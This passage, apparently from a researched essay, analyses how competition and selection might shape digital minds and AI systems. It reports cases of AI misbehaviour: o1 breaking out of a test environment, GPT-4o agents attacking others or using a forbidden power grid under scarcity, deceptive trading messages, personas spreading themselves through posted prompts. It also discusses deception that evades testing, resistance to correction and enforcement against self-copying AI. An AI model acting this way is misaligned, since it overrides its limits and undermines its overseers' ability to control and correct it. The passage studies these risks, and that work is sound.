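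One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks defence has about an 80 per cent chance of being stronger than attack in space, and so expects unchecked locusts to destroy only about 20 per cent of the future's value. But defence protects only what a party already holds. In the example of the two civilisations, both have perfect defences, and the slower one still ends up with almost nothing. The 20 per cent estimate therefore holds only if the parties also differ little in speed or agree early on who may settle where. The commenter lists a race to launch probes as a separate danger, because it would disadvantage anyone who wanted time to reflect.

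Locusts may never exist, and Carlsmith concedes that his choice of opponent is "a little cheat-sy". He can pick the values that do best against ours from all possible values, whereas a real contest will include only values that somebody has or builds into a machine. He adds that competitiveness depends on the setting, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. But a party could gain an advantage without being a complete locust, by lying when others won't, skipping the reflection that would have revealed a mistake, or having no frail humans to protect.

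An audience member suggested that markets reward goodness because firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to demand in proportion to the buyer's wealth. If unconscious machines that wanted staples and paperclips owned most of the wealth, the market would serve them very efficiently. He concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locust-like values, though he finds the power needed to impose it frightening.

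### Would a subsistence world be bad?

Hanson defends the emulation economy, in which competition might destroy what this report has so far called "good values". He argues that the result would not be so bad, because copies who multiply prefer many poorer lives to one rich one. History gives him some support, since most people before industrialisation lived on little and presumably still thought their lives worth living. A digital mind could also live at subsistence without hunger, cold or illness.

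Philosophers disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, while the average view divides that sum by the number of people. We can compare the two views by imagining a population that shares 1,000 units of resources, where each person's welfare is the logarithm of their share. A person with 1 unit then has zero welfare, which represents a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

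| Population | Resources each | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 | 230 |
| 368 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 368 |
| 900 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,250 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −279 |

The average view favours one very rich person, and the total view favours 368 people with 2.7 units each. Even someone who holds the total view therefore has a reason to want copying to stop well before life is barely worth living. On the total view, though, 900 people with 1.1 units each are much better than one person with everything, while 1,250 people with 0.8 units each are much worse than nobody at all. A small difference in the subsistence level therefore decides whether a Malthusian world is very good or terrible. *Utopia in the Fog* considers the possibility that population grows until welfare is neutral or worse. The Malthusian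 model doesn't rule this out, because growth stops when an additional mind can't cover its own upkeep, whether or not its life would be worth living.

If population growth stops at Hanson's values limit, where capable minds no longer think another copy is worth making, the existing minds probably find their lives tolerable. If growth continues to the subsistence limit, selection will already have changed what minds find tolerable.

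The table also ties welfare to income more closely than it should for software. Developers could perhaps build a mind that was content with just enough to pay its rent, or one that was miserable with a fortune. If cheerful and miserable minds were equally productive, competition would not favour either, and owners who cared even slightly could choose the cheerful ones at no cost. If fear or pain made minds work 1 per cent harder, choosing cheerful ones would become one of the costs that compound.

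All of this assumes that someone is conscious to experience it. Carlsmith treats it as an open question whether every intelligent agent that can model itself and examine its own thinking is conscious. If every such agent is, even a world of locusts would contain a great deal of experience, because locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems. He is less confident that pleasure, beauty or kindness would survive, and notes that people who cooperate with their equals are often not kind to the weak. If such agents can function without consciousness, competition could produce the society Bostrom describes, which has no conscious members.

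Doubts about whether copies are conscious make less difference to the total view than one might expect. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that they are, the expected welfare of 900 copies on 1.1 units each is 9.5, which still exceeds the 6.9 of one rich person who is certainly conscious. For 1,250 copies on 0.8 units each, it is −28. A lower chance of consciousness brings both figures closer to zero but cannot make the second one positive.

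## Whether bounded AI services escape selection

Honesty puts a lineage of digital minds at a disadvantage because the lineage has to compete for its own survival. Most software does not compete in that way, and Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI need not either. He proposes thinking of AI as a collection of services instead of as a mind. A service performs a task for somebody, such as translating a document or designing an engine. He calls a range of services wide enough to cover nearly every task "comprehensive AI services."

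Services can also develop new services. In his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) reasons that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. Suppose a farmer needs software that recognises a rare crop disease. One service turns the request into a specification, others collect photographs and train a detector, another tests it, and a person approves its release. The farmer now has a new service, although no system has copied or modified itself. Drexler thinks this process can do the work that others expect from artificial general intelligence. Agents would then be one kind of product, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

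Scott Alexander's *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* gives the example of a future Google Translate that handles multilingual puns better than any human. It would still be a translation app, with no wish to take over the world or even to become better at translating.

### Why a fixed budget removes the reason to copy

Suppose a developer gives a translation system 100 units of computing power for each document and scores only the finished translation in training. A system that spends 10 units copying itself to another machine has 90 left for translating, so its score will probably fall. Training therefore weakens any tendency to copy itself to other machines. The system might do better by dividing a long document among ten temporary copies, but those would end with the job. Greater intelligence doesn't change this, since it would just help the system make better use of the 100 units.

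The argument depends on how far the scoring extends beyond the task. If the developer also rewards the system when a customer comes back the next month, the system can gain by flattering customers or by saving files in a format that rival software can't open. An agent told to run a shop at a profit for a year has a deadline, but until then it has a reason to stay switched on and perhaps to run more copies of itself.

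Something outside the system also has to enforce the budget, because a model given a narrow task can still go beyond its limits to complete it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by campaigners against superintelligent AI, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

Even a system that only gives advice might recommend removing its own limits. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of an owner who asks an AI for the best plan that uses the resources the owner controls. The AI is one of those resources, possibly the most effective, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The owner can rule out such plans, but then has to accept a worse one.

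Drexler describes his model as partly a prescription and doesn't claim that services are automatically safe. He warns that they could help people build dangerous agents, and says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

### Four things that selection can act on

Selection requires variation, inheritance and different rates of reproduction, but it doesn't require anything to benefit from being copied. A service that never copies itself can still spread because people keep choosing it. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators should therefore assess the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve. The table applies the three conditions to a running instance of a service and to three things that outlast it.

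| What might spread | How it varies | How it passes on its traits | What determines its success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running instance | Hardly at all, if every instance starts from the same file | It doesn't, if the operator erases its memory after the job | The number of jobs |
| A model and its successors | Training, cost, manner towards users | Developers reuse weights, data and methods | Sales, test results, the difficulty of replacing it |
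| A firm or state that uses AI | How much it automates and what it forbids | It keeps its software and routines, and others imitate them | Profit, investment, military strength |
| A prompt or persona | Wording and character | Users copy the text | How many readers try it and repost it |

Even if the running instances of a bounded AI service escape selection, the model behind them may not. Suppose two translation models, A and B, start with equal numbers of jobs, and the operator deletes every instance when its job ends. On average, each job A does leads to one more job for A, and each job B does leads to 1.05 more for B. After 50 rounds, B does about 11.5 times as many jobs as A, or 92 per cent of the total. B may get more jobs because it translates better, or because it ends every translation by suggesting another. Drexler himself allows that competition may favour AI systems that produce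 "perversely appealing" messages.

A model can also pass on traits without anyone copying it. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* points out that developers who train a new model from scratch still reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. It also argues that a system deeply embedded in daily operations is more likely to remain in use than one that is easy to switch off. A bounded service could have this advantage merely because a lot of other software depends on it.

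Text can spread even if the underlying model stays the same. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that selection may act on cultural items as well as on individuals, and that changing prompts can alter an agent's behaviour faster than retraining. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers whether people and their AI devices could together become a new unit of selection. For example, if children inherited their parents' digital assistants, assistants that encouraged large families would become more common.

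The running instance's escape from selection still matters for abundance. A translation service claims no share of output, so in the earlier example of free entry, the owners of fixed inputs would keep the $15,625 left over after running costs. Owners would also stop adding instances once another would cost more than it earned. They might still reinvest everything, but the pressure to do so would come from competition with other owners. A bounded service might still be conscious, however, so people might demand a share on its behalf.

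### Why tools tend to become agents

AI services will stay bounded only if customers are content with bounded services, and the essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that customers won't be. A tool AI gives information and leaves every action to a human, while an agent AI acts on its own. Gwern expects agents to be more useful because they can act without waiting for a human, and more intelligent because they can learn which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think.

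Waiting for human approval can cause long delays. Suppose a job takes 500 steps of ten seconds each. An agent working alone finishes in 83 minutes. If a human spends two minutes approving every step, the job takes 18 hours. But if the human checks the work at only five points, for two minutes each, it takes 93 minutes, so a firm can keep some supervision while adding little delay.

Gwern's argument seems right about the direction of demand, but customers who want longer jobs don't necessarily want a system that acts to prolong its own existence. An agent can work for a week on a fixed budget and then stop. The difficult cases are jobs with no natural end, such as making as much money as possible. An owner who gives an agent that job will probably want it to keep going, acquire more resources and make more copies whenever they pay for themselves.

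### Obedient services in competing firms

Hendrycks expects competition to make such open-ended jobs common. In his scenario, a company starts by checking its AI's work carefully, drops the checks after months without a mistake, then gives the AI vague goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Less scrupulous firms replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent under the looser rule has every option a law-abiding one has and more, so it will do better wherever breaking the law gives it an advantage.

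Drexler, by contrast, sees little competitive incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. How much growth a firm loses by leaving these decisions to people depends on how often they arise. If a firm stops growing while its managers deliberate, and they spend two days on each of four decisions a year, it loses eight days of growth annually. An otherwise identical rival that never pauses would be only about twice as large after doubling 44 times, the number of doublings that would take industry to the Sun's whole output. If the firm has to make a two-day decision every week, the rival would be about 6,000 times as large. Drexler's view is therefore plausible for occasional choices about a firm's direction, but less so if AI speeds up markets so much that such choices arise every few days.

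Human control can weaken even if every AI system is obedient. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, companies automate their management and production, and they trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The web then uses up resources that humans need and machines don't. No single person or machine is responsible, because every firm is responding to pressure from the others.

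One reply is that a fully automated firm could still serve its shareholders. It could take part in the web, produce as efficiently as its rivals, and pay out or invest its profits as the shareholders wished. Automation alone, then, need not make firms abandon their owners. But serving shareholders doesn't help people who own no shares or prevent damage to air or water that no firm has to pay for. The reply also assumes that shareholders can understand the firm well enough to notice when it stops serving them.

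*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the concern to governments and culture. It argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and those that spend less on humans may outcompete the rest. This could happen without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile system. For instance, a government that collects its taxes from automated firms could neglect its citizens even if every AI service it used did exactly what officials asked.

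*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose influence. If progress depended on institutions that were breaking down, it might stall and give people time to react. This is a fair reason to doubt that disempowerment would run smoothly to the end, but it is less reassuring if the automated parts of the economy are the ones that keep working.

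### What breeders would have to control

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute whether selection would make AI systems selfish at all. They say that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. The three conditions cover any process in which some kinds leave more successors than others, including dog breeding, but the prediction of selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Dog breeders produced docile dogs by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from mating.

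Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development looks more like breeding than natural selection, because people decide which systems to build, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Engineers also make large, planned changes and borrow from rivals, while wild species change mostly by small steps and inherit mostly from their parents. Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction, so house cats count as only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would have "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree that competition among such systems could be very dangerous.

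A domesticated system can still be dangerous, as when an army with full control over its weapons' reproduction selects the most lethal ones. In civilian markets, Boudry and Friederich expect customers and regulators to select for safety, as they did in aviation, where airlines compete on their safety records. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early fears that competition would erode its standards.

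These examples are better evidence about harm to customers than about harm to others. Passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash, but a firm gains when its AI salesman manipulates other people, so it has a reason to buy more AI salesmen. Regulators can change that incentive, but only if they can detect the manipulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI's enormous range of uses makes it harder to regulate than reactors, which fail in a limited number of well-understood ways.

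Breeders also have to see the traits they want to remove. Müller and colleagues argue that people can test complex AI systems only by observing their behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million instances that each did 100 tasks a day would fail 30,000 times a day.

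An unwanted trait can spread even though nobody selects for it. Suppose developers keep the most useful tenth of their candidate models each generation, and successors fully inherit their traits. The chosen models are on average about 1.75 standard deviations more useful than their generation as a whole. If usefulness correlates at 0.2 with resistance to correction, average resistance rises by 0.35 standard deviations per generation. Developers could offset this by first discarding the half of the candidates that score worst on a test for resistance. By my calculation, the test would need a correlation of about 0.4 with actual resistance. A mediocre test could therefore be enough if developers run it every generation and accept losing half their candidates.

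Researchers disagree about how an AI's usefulness affects people's ability to control it. In an exchange that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which affects how controllable it is, while farmers select animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't. Boudry answers that chess programs now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control. That is true, but a chess program is a bounded service whose only actions are moves on a board. The example therefore supports Drexler's case for narrow tasks more than it supports confidence that people could control an agent with a bank account.

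Deception would make testing harder, because a system that can infer what its breeders want can behave well until they release it. Boudry and Friederich call this argument nearly circular, since a system with no selfish goals has no reason to deceive. They may be right that selection needs an existing trait to act on. But Boudry also says that models produce deceptive text because they learn from human writing, and selection could act on that. If deceptive models did even slightly better in tests than honest ones, testing would spread deception instead of removing it. Boudry replies that deception is a disadvantage to a model because developers retrain models they catch deceiving, but this applies only to the deception they catch.

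Control becomes even harder when AI systems design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a case where humans control selection, by deciding which lineages receive computing power, while the programs control how offspring differ from their parents. These are the two terms of the Price equation. If every generation made its successors a little harder to correct, humans would have to select against that trait each time just to keep it from increasing. Boudry and Friederich note that losing human control wouldn't have to mean blind selection, because advanced systems might plan their own evolution, but this is reassuring only if those plans suit us.

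According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and "absolute and complete". That standard is demanding, and centralised control is a problem for anyone who wants power to stay distributed. Boudry doubts that a lapse in control would be catastrophic. He expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, but thinks defenders could contain them much as they have contained computer viruses for decades. Feral copies of a docile model would start out docile, and exact copying would keep them that way until someone altered them or they learned something new.

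### Selection on systems already in use

When Drexler wrote in 2019, a translation program was a natural example of AI. By 2026, leading developers were also selling agents that carry out long jobs with little supervision. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attributes the change to users' demand for agents and developers' profit from supplying them. This claim is advocacy rather than measurement, but the developers' conduct fits it. For example, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem. The Hugging Face attack, which happened during an evaluation, shows the risk of bounds that are stated but not enforced. Both cases support Gwern's prediction that tools will give way to agents, but neither shows selection for selfishness.

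There is some evidence that users' attachment can keep a model in service. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The people who protested online were a self-selected group, so their posts are a poor guide to how many users cared or why. The episode fits Hendrycks's point that systems people find hard to give up last longer. It also fits domestication, since OpenAI made every decision about the model's survival.

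*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 post by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, describes personas, the characters that a chatbot adopts in conversation. These personas, mostly from GPT-4o, encouraged users to post prompts online that other people could paste into their own chats to call up a similar character. The prompts could remain online after each conversation ended on schedule, so limiting the running instance would not stop the persona from spreading.

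Lopez's evidence is mostly public posts, so it is suggestive at best. People who post them are unlikely to be typical users, and it is hard to tell how much of a persona comes from the user. The posts show variation and copying, but they don't establish that some versions spread faster because of traits they pass on. A researcher could test this by giving different prompts to randomly chosen users and counting how many repost each one.

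Such a count would also show whether a persona can sustain itself. Suppose 1,000 people see each post, one in 500 tries the prompt, and half of those who try it repost it. Each post then leads to one more on average, so the persona barely maintains its numbers. If a developer retrained its model so that half as many users reposted the prompt, each post would lead to only half a post on average, and the persona would die out unless something else revived it.

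## What the loss of slack does to cooperation

In Drexler's sharing example, two equal parties hold 1,000 units each after thousandfold growth, and a grab for everything is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 91 per cent. If each party has also grown from one member to 500, sharing gives each member 2 units. Winning everything gives each member of the winning side 4 units, while losing leaves each member of the losing side with 1. Since ln 2 is half of ln 4, the gamble is worth taking whenever its chance of success is above 50 per cent, the same threshold as if resources had only doubled and the population had not grown.

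This assumes that the parties care about income per head. A party that valued its total holdings, however many members shared them, would still need a 91 per cent chance of winning. The calculation also assumes that the winner takes almost everything and leaves the losers 1 unit, enough for only one member. The other 499 presumably die, so they are not counted in an average over survivors. If all 500 losers instead keep 1 unit each, the winners get 3 units per head, and the threshold is ln 2 / ln 3, or 63 per cent.

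| Growth in each side's population | Units per head if they share | Gamble pays above, if the winner takes nearly everything | Gamble pays above, if every loser keeps 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 91% | 91% |
| 10-fold | 100 | 87% | 87% |
| 100-fold | 10 | 77% | 78% |
| 500-fold | 2 | 50% | 63% |
| 900-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 53% |
| 1,000-fold | 1 | 0% | Nothing to win |

The two assumptions give very different results near subsistence. In the third column, parties with nothing to spare will gamble at any odds, but only because losing is assumed to be no worse than carrying on. People with no spare wealth can still lose their lives. If losing is as bad as living on a tenth of a unit, the threshold after 500-fold population growth rises from 50 to 81 per cent.

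The gain from conquest may not last long either. The winners are back to 2 units each once their numbers have doubled, which takes a month if they are minds that copy themselves monthly. Conquest therefore gains little for a party that wants a high income per head, unless it can control its own numbers afterwards, but a party that wants more members for their own sake has a better reason to fight.

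### Cheating when the future is uncertain

Most cooperation consists of many small exchanges instead of one large bet. Suppose two parties deal with each other over many rounds, each choosing in every round whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a party that cheats a cooperator gets 5. Under a grim-trigger strategy, each side cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round.

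Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a party gives to the next round relative to the present one. Permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

A party that might not survive until the next round has less reason to care about it. If its discount factor is 0.9 and its chance of surviving each round is 0.99, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89, and it cooperates. If its chance of survival drops to 0.5, the effective factor drops to 0.45, and the party cheats.

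Ordinary poverty would not have this effect, because the chance of survival has to fall below 56 per cent a round. The length of a round depends on how quickly the other side can notice cheating and respond. A party with a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year has a 94 per cent chance of surviving the month. If its partner checks monthly, its effective factor is at least 0.85, and it has good reason to stay honest.

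Many parties with almost nothing to spare do cooperate. A supermarket may keep only a few pence of profit from each pound of sales, yet it still pays its suppliers. The formula helps to explain why. If rent takes 2.9 from every payoff, cooperating leaves only 0.1, but the threshold is still 0.5 because it depends on the differences between payoffs. Poverty can even make cooperation easier to sustain. If a cheat who loses its partners cannot survive, cheating earns 5 once and nothing afterwards, and the threshold falls to 0.4. Even the party with a 50 per cent chance of survival would then cooperate. This may partly explain why some poor farming and fishing communities have kept strict rules about shared water and fish, since an expelled member has no savings to live on.

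This reply seems right about steady poverty, but it is weaker when a party faces an emergency. Someone who needs 4 units to survive the present round will die if they cooperate for 3, so no later punishment can deter them from cheating. Reserves prevent such emergencies, but a party that saves 0.1 units a round needs ten rounds to save 1. The supermarket is also an imperfect example, because it relies on courts and police that other people's taxes help pay for, and its owners don't die if it goes bankrupt. It shows that a party with a thin margin can cooperate within a richer society, which is easier than maintaining order where everyone's margin is thin.

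### Droughts and civil war

Poor countries have more civil wars, but war also makes countries poor. Satyanath, Miguel and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tried to separate the two effects using rainfall, which affects farm incomes but cannot be changed by war. In 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999, they found that a fall of five percentage points in economic growth raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by about half.

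Their method used year-to-year changes in rainfall. Ciccone (2011), in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected that rainfall tends to return to normal, so a large drop may mean that the previous year was unusually wet. He found that the original result came from conflicts that followed high rainfall two years earlier, not drought. In data up to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and civil war.

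Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that their result holds when they use levels of rainfall instead of changes. An earlier rebuttal, *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*, had attributed a previous version of Ciccone's findings to faulty code and outdated conflict data. Miguel and Satyanath also pointed out that rainfall had less influence on growth after 2000. If so, the later data provide little evidence about what poverty does, because rainfall no longer changed incomes much. But the original figure of one half looks fragile, since it depends heavily on how researchers measure a drought.

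Reviews that pool many studies find a more consistent link between climate and violence. *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, a 2013 review of 60 studies, estimated that conflict between groups rises 14 per cent for each standard deviation towards warmer weather or more extreme rainfall. *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2014) estimated 11.3 per cent for temperature. A later review with far more studies, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, reports smaller but still highly significant average effects. These figures probably overstate the effect of scarcity itself, because the later review lists income as only one of several possible causes, and heat might make people more violent without making them poorer.

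The effect of a shortage also depends on where people go in response. *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change and Conflict in Africa* (2024) studies herders who move their animals with the seasons. When rainfall in such a group's territory drops by one standard deviation, the risk of conflict in a nearby area rises from 3.5 to 4.3 per cent. The same drop in other groups' territory has almost no effect on conflict nearby, presumably because those groups stay where they are.

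Unequal shortages may be especially dangerous. The World Economic Forum (2016) published an analysis of 214 ethnic homelands in which a one-standard-deviation increase in rainfall inequality between groups was associated with a rise of 16 percentage points in ethnic conflict, from an average of 18 per cent. Insurance seems to help, as Burke, Hsiang and Miguel report in their column *Climate change and conflict* that safety-net programmes weaken the link between climate shocks and violence.

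Malthusian poverty differs from a drought because it is permanent. A drought reduces what farmers lose by leaving their fields to fight, but it doesn't change the long-run value of the land they could win. Permanent poverty reduces both what they lose by fighting and the value of what they could win. The rainfall studies are therefore better evidence about sudden losses than about a population that has lived at subsistence for generations. They still matter for such a population, because it has no reserves to absorb a bad year.

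### Experiments with language-model agents

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents share a resource such as a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit, so the agents can catch 50 tons a month between them indefinitely. GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, while most models never did. Adding a selfish newcomer to a group of four lowered GPT-4o's success rate to 33 per cent. The agents had no minimum catch to meet, so scarcity cannot explain these failures. Piatti and colleagues attribute them mainly to the agents' inability to foresee the long-term effects of their choices.

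*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) added scarcity to the lake. Each of the five agents needs 7 units a round, so the group needs 35. An agent that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings drops out permanently. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The table shows how often a group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving.

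| Sustainable catch per round | Groups without laws | Groups that could make laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls from 50 to 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Falls from 50 to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The power to make laws appears to have helped when fish were plentiful, though the improvement is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It made little difference when fish were scarce. These figures are a poor measure of willingness to cooperate because survival is harder when there are fewer fish. When the sustainable catch is 28 units, five agents who each take only the 7 units they need are already overfishing.

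A reserve helped a good deal. When Rehm gave groups on the poorest lake a treasury of 100 units, 27.5 per cent of them avoided starvation, and nearly all of those kept all five members by redistributing the reserve. The treasury could have covered the final shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game, so the groups that failed had enough slack to survive. Letting agents reason at length before acting also raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, but every successful group had removed at least one member. But more reasoning doesn't reliably improve cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, in which everyone benefits from contributions that each player would rather leave to others.

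Some agents attack others when resources run out. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials. GPT-4.1 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. The percentages are consistent with as few as six trials per condition, so the exact rates mean little, but the differences between models are large.

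Milder misconduct may increase as well. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), agents that share a battery cooperate for a much shorter time when it holds less energy, then turn to a power grid they are forbidden to use. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that trading agents with low stocks had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending deceptive or otherwise misaligned messages. When other AI models judged the messages, the estimate fell to between 1.1 and 1.4 and was no longer statistically significant.

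Other experiments suggest that scarcity matters less than the agents' goals. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which five small models use up energy as they generate text and earn more by answering questions correctly. Agents donated energy when told to maximise the group's energy but not when told to maximise their own, whether they had 12 questions to choose from each day or six. But even with six questions, the three smallest models earned more than they spent when competing, so halving the supply did not remove their slack.

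*TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation in which agents can also reproduce, found more aggression under abundance than in most other conditions, and better coordination under moderate scarcity. Scarcity also made Rehm's agents more willing to sacrifice themselves in a separate test, where they accepted a law removing them from the group 4 per cent of the time under abundance and 34 per cent when the lake could not feed everyone. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised the scarcity figure to 91 per cent, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. Designers may therefore influence cooperation more than scarcity does, at least while they control the agents' instructions.

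### Enforcement and gifts

Keeping agreements requires enforcement, but the gains from cooperation can make up for the resources it uses. In the repeated game, each party gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, so each could put up to 2 a round into enforcement and be no worse off than if both cheated. According to *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), experiments with people who share a resource show that letting members punish one another makes its use much more sustainable. A population at subsistence could therefore have honest trade and secure property, as long as it sets up enforcement before an emergency and gains at least as much as enforcement uses.

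Unlike reciprocal cooperation, gifts to the weak bring no return. A grim-trigger strategy protects only those whose cooperation is worth having. If a person who owns nothing and cannot compete for work refuses to cooperate, nobody else loses anything. Support for such people has to come from somebody's surplus. If subsistence is 1 unit, a person with 1,000 units could support 999 others, while it would take ten people with 1.1 units each to support one. If everyone had exactly 1 unit, nobody could support anyone else.

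Generosity can also use up the slack it depends on. In the baseline version of Hansen and colleagues' simulation, the most generous model earned 1.39 units of energy for every unit it spent when competing. When its goal was to maximise the group's energy, it spent 29 per cent of its turns on donations and earned only 0.71 units for every unit it spent. The models' donations went almost entirely to the two largest models, which spent more than they earned and soon needed rescuing again. The most generous model ran out of energy in two of the five runs.

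Low wages alone would not rule out gifts, because the owners of fixed inputs would still have a large surplus and could support many people. A law could require support for the weak, so that stingy parties could not gain an advantage over generous ones, but it could not collect a surplus that copying had already used up.

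## Limiting reproduction through a single authority

A law limiting copying could keep copies from using up the surplus, but only if nobody could escape the law. Suppose a hundred states agree to a limit and one refuses. If its digital workforce doubles every month, the others have to stop it, copy as fast as it does, or fall behind. Bostrom argues that such problems may be unsolvable while there are many independent powers at the top. A singleton, meaning a single authority at the top, could solve this one by deciding which kinds of mind may multiply and how fast.

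In the replicator equation, a singleton limits reproduction by changing the growth rates. If honest minds grow by 50 per cent a year and dishonest ones by 60, the dishonest ones gain share. If the singleton holds both to 10 per cent, the shares stop changing, and no rival power can undo this by offering the dishonest minds better terms. This is a good argument that a singleton could stop harmful selection but a weaker one that nothing else could, and Bostrom himself says only that this "may" be so.

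A singleton need not be a dictatorship, and a democratic one could contain as much variety as a liberal state. By Bostrom's definition, a treaty organisation would qualify if it could enforce its rules on every state, including one that tried to withdraw. A world government on Earth would not qualify while independent space colonies were within reach. A colony's members could multiply outside the government's control and return in greater numbers.

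### What the authority would have to do

The authority would need to know where the world's computing capacity is. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Household devices are easier to hide, but in the earlier example a billion of them had only 0.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so an authority that cared only about abundance could ignore them for a while. But if a device can run a hundredth of a mind today and its computing power doubles every two years, it will be able to run a whole one in about 13 years.

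Suppose the authority caps the supply of labour at eight times its original level and requires a licence for each copy. In the earlier example, where the wage varies as L^(-1/3), the wage then settles at $25 an hour. A copy costs $2 an hour to run, so a licence is worth $23 an hour. If the authority auctions licences, bidders will pay nearly all of that, and the copies will live at subsistence even though the cap holds the wage at $25. The surplus goes to whoever receives the auction revenue. Selection also continues under the cap, because the lineages that earn most can outbid the rest. A fixed quota for each lineage would stop this, but it would also keep out new kinds of mind, however good they were.

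A licence worth $23 an hour creates a strong incentive to run a copy without one. If the penalty is the loss of a $30,000 machine, an unlicensed copy is profitable unless the authority finds it within 54 days. If the authority allows no copying at all, the wage stays at $50 and an unlicensed copy becomes profitable after only 26 days. A limit that preserves more slack therefore needs faster or harsher enforcement.

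Speed matters even more against a replicator that runs on stolen machines. The table shows how many illegal copies there would be by the time of removal, starting from 1,000 at detection, if they could find enough hardware.

| Delay before removal | Copies double monthly | Copies double weekly | Copies double every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,020 | 1,100 | 1,260 |
| 1 week | 1,180 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
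| 30 days | 2,000 | 19,500 | 1 million |
| 60 days | 4,000 | 380,000 | 1 billion |

A court that heard a case within two months would be fast by present standards but too slow to stop the copies in the last column. The authority would have to shut machines down first, probably on an automated system's decision, and hear appeals later. If the copies are people, a mistake would suspend somebody who had done nothing wrong. Saving each suspended mind intact would make the mistake reversible, though that person would still lose time.

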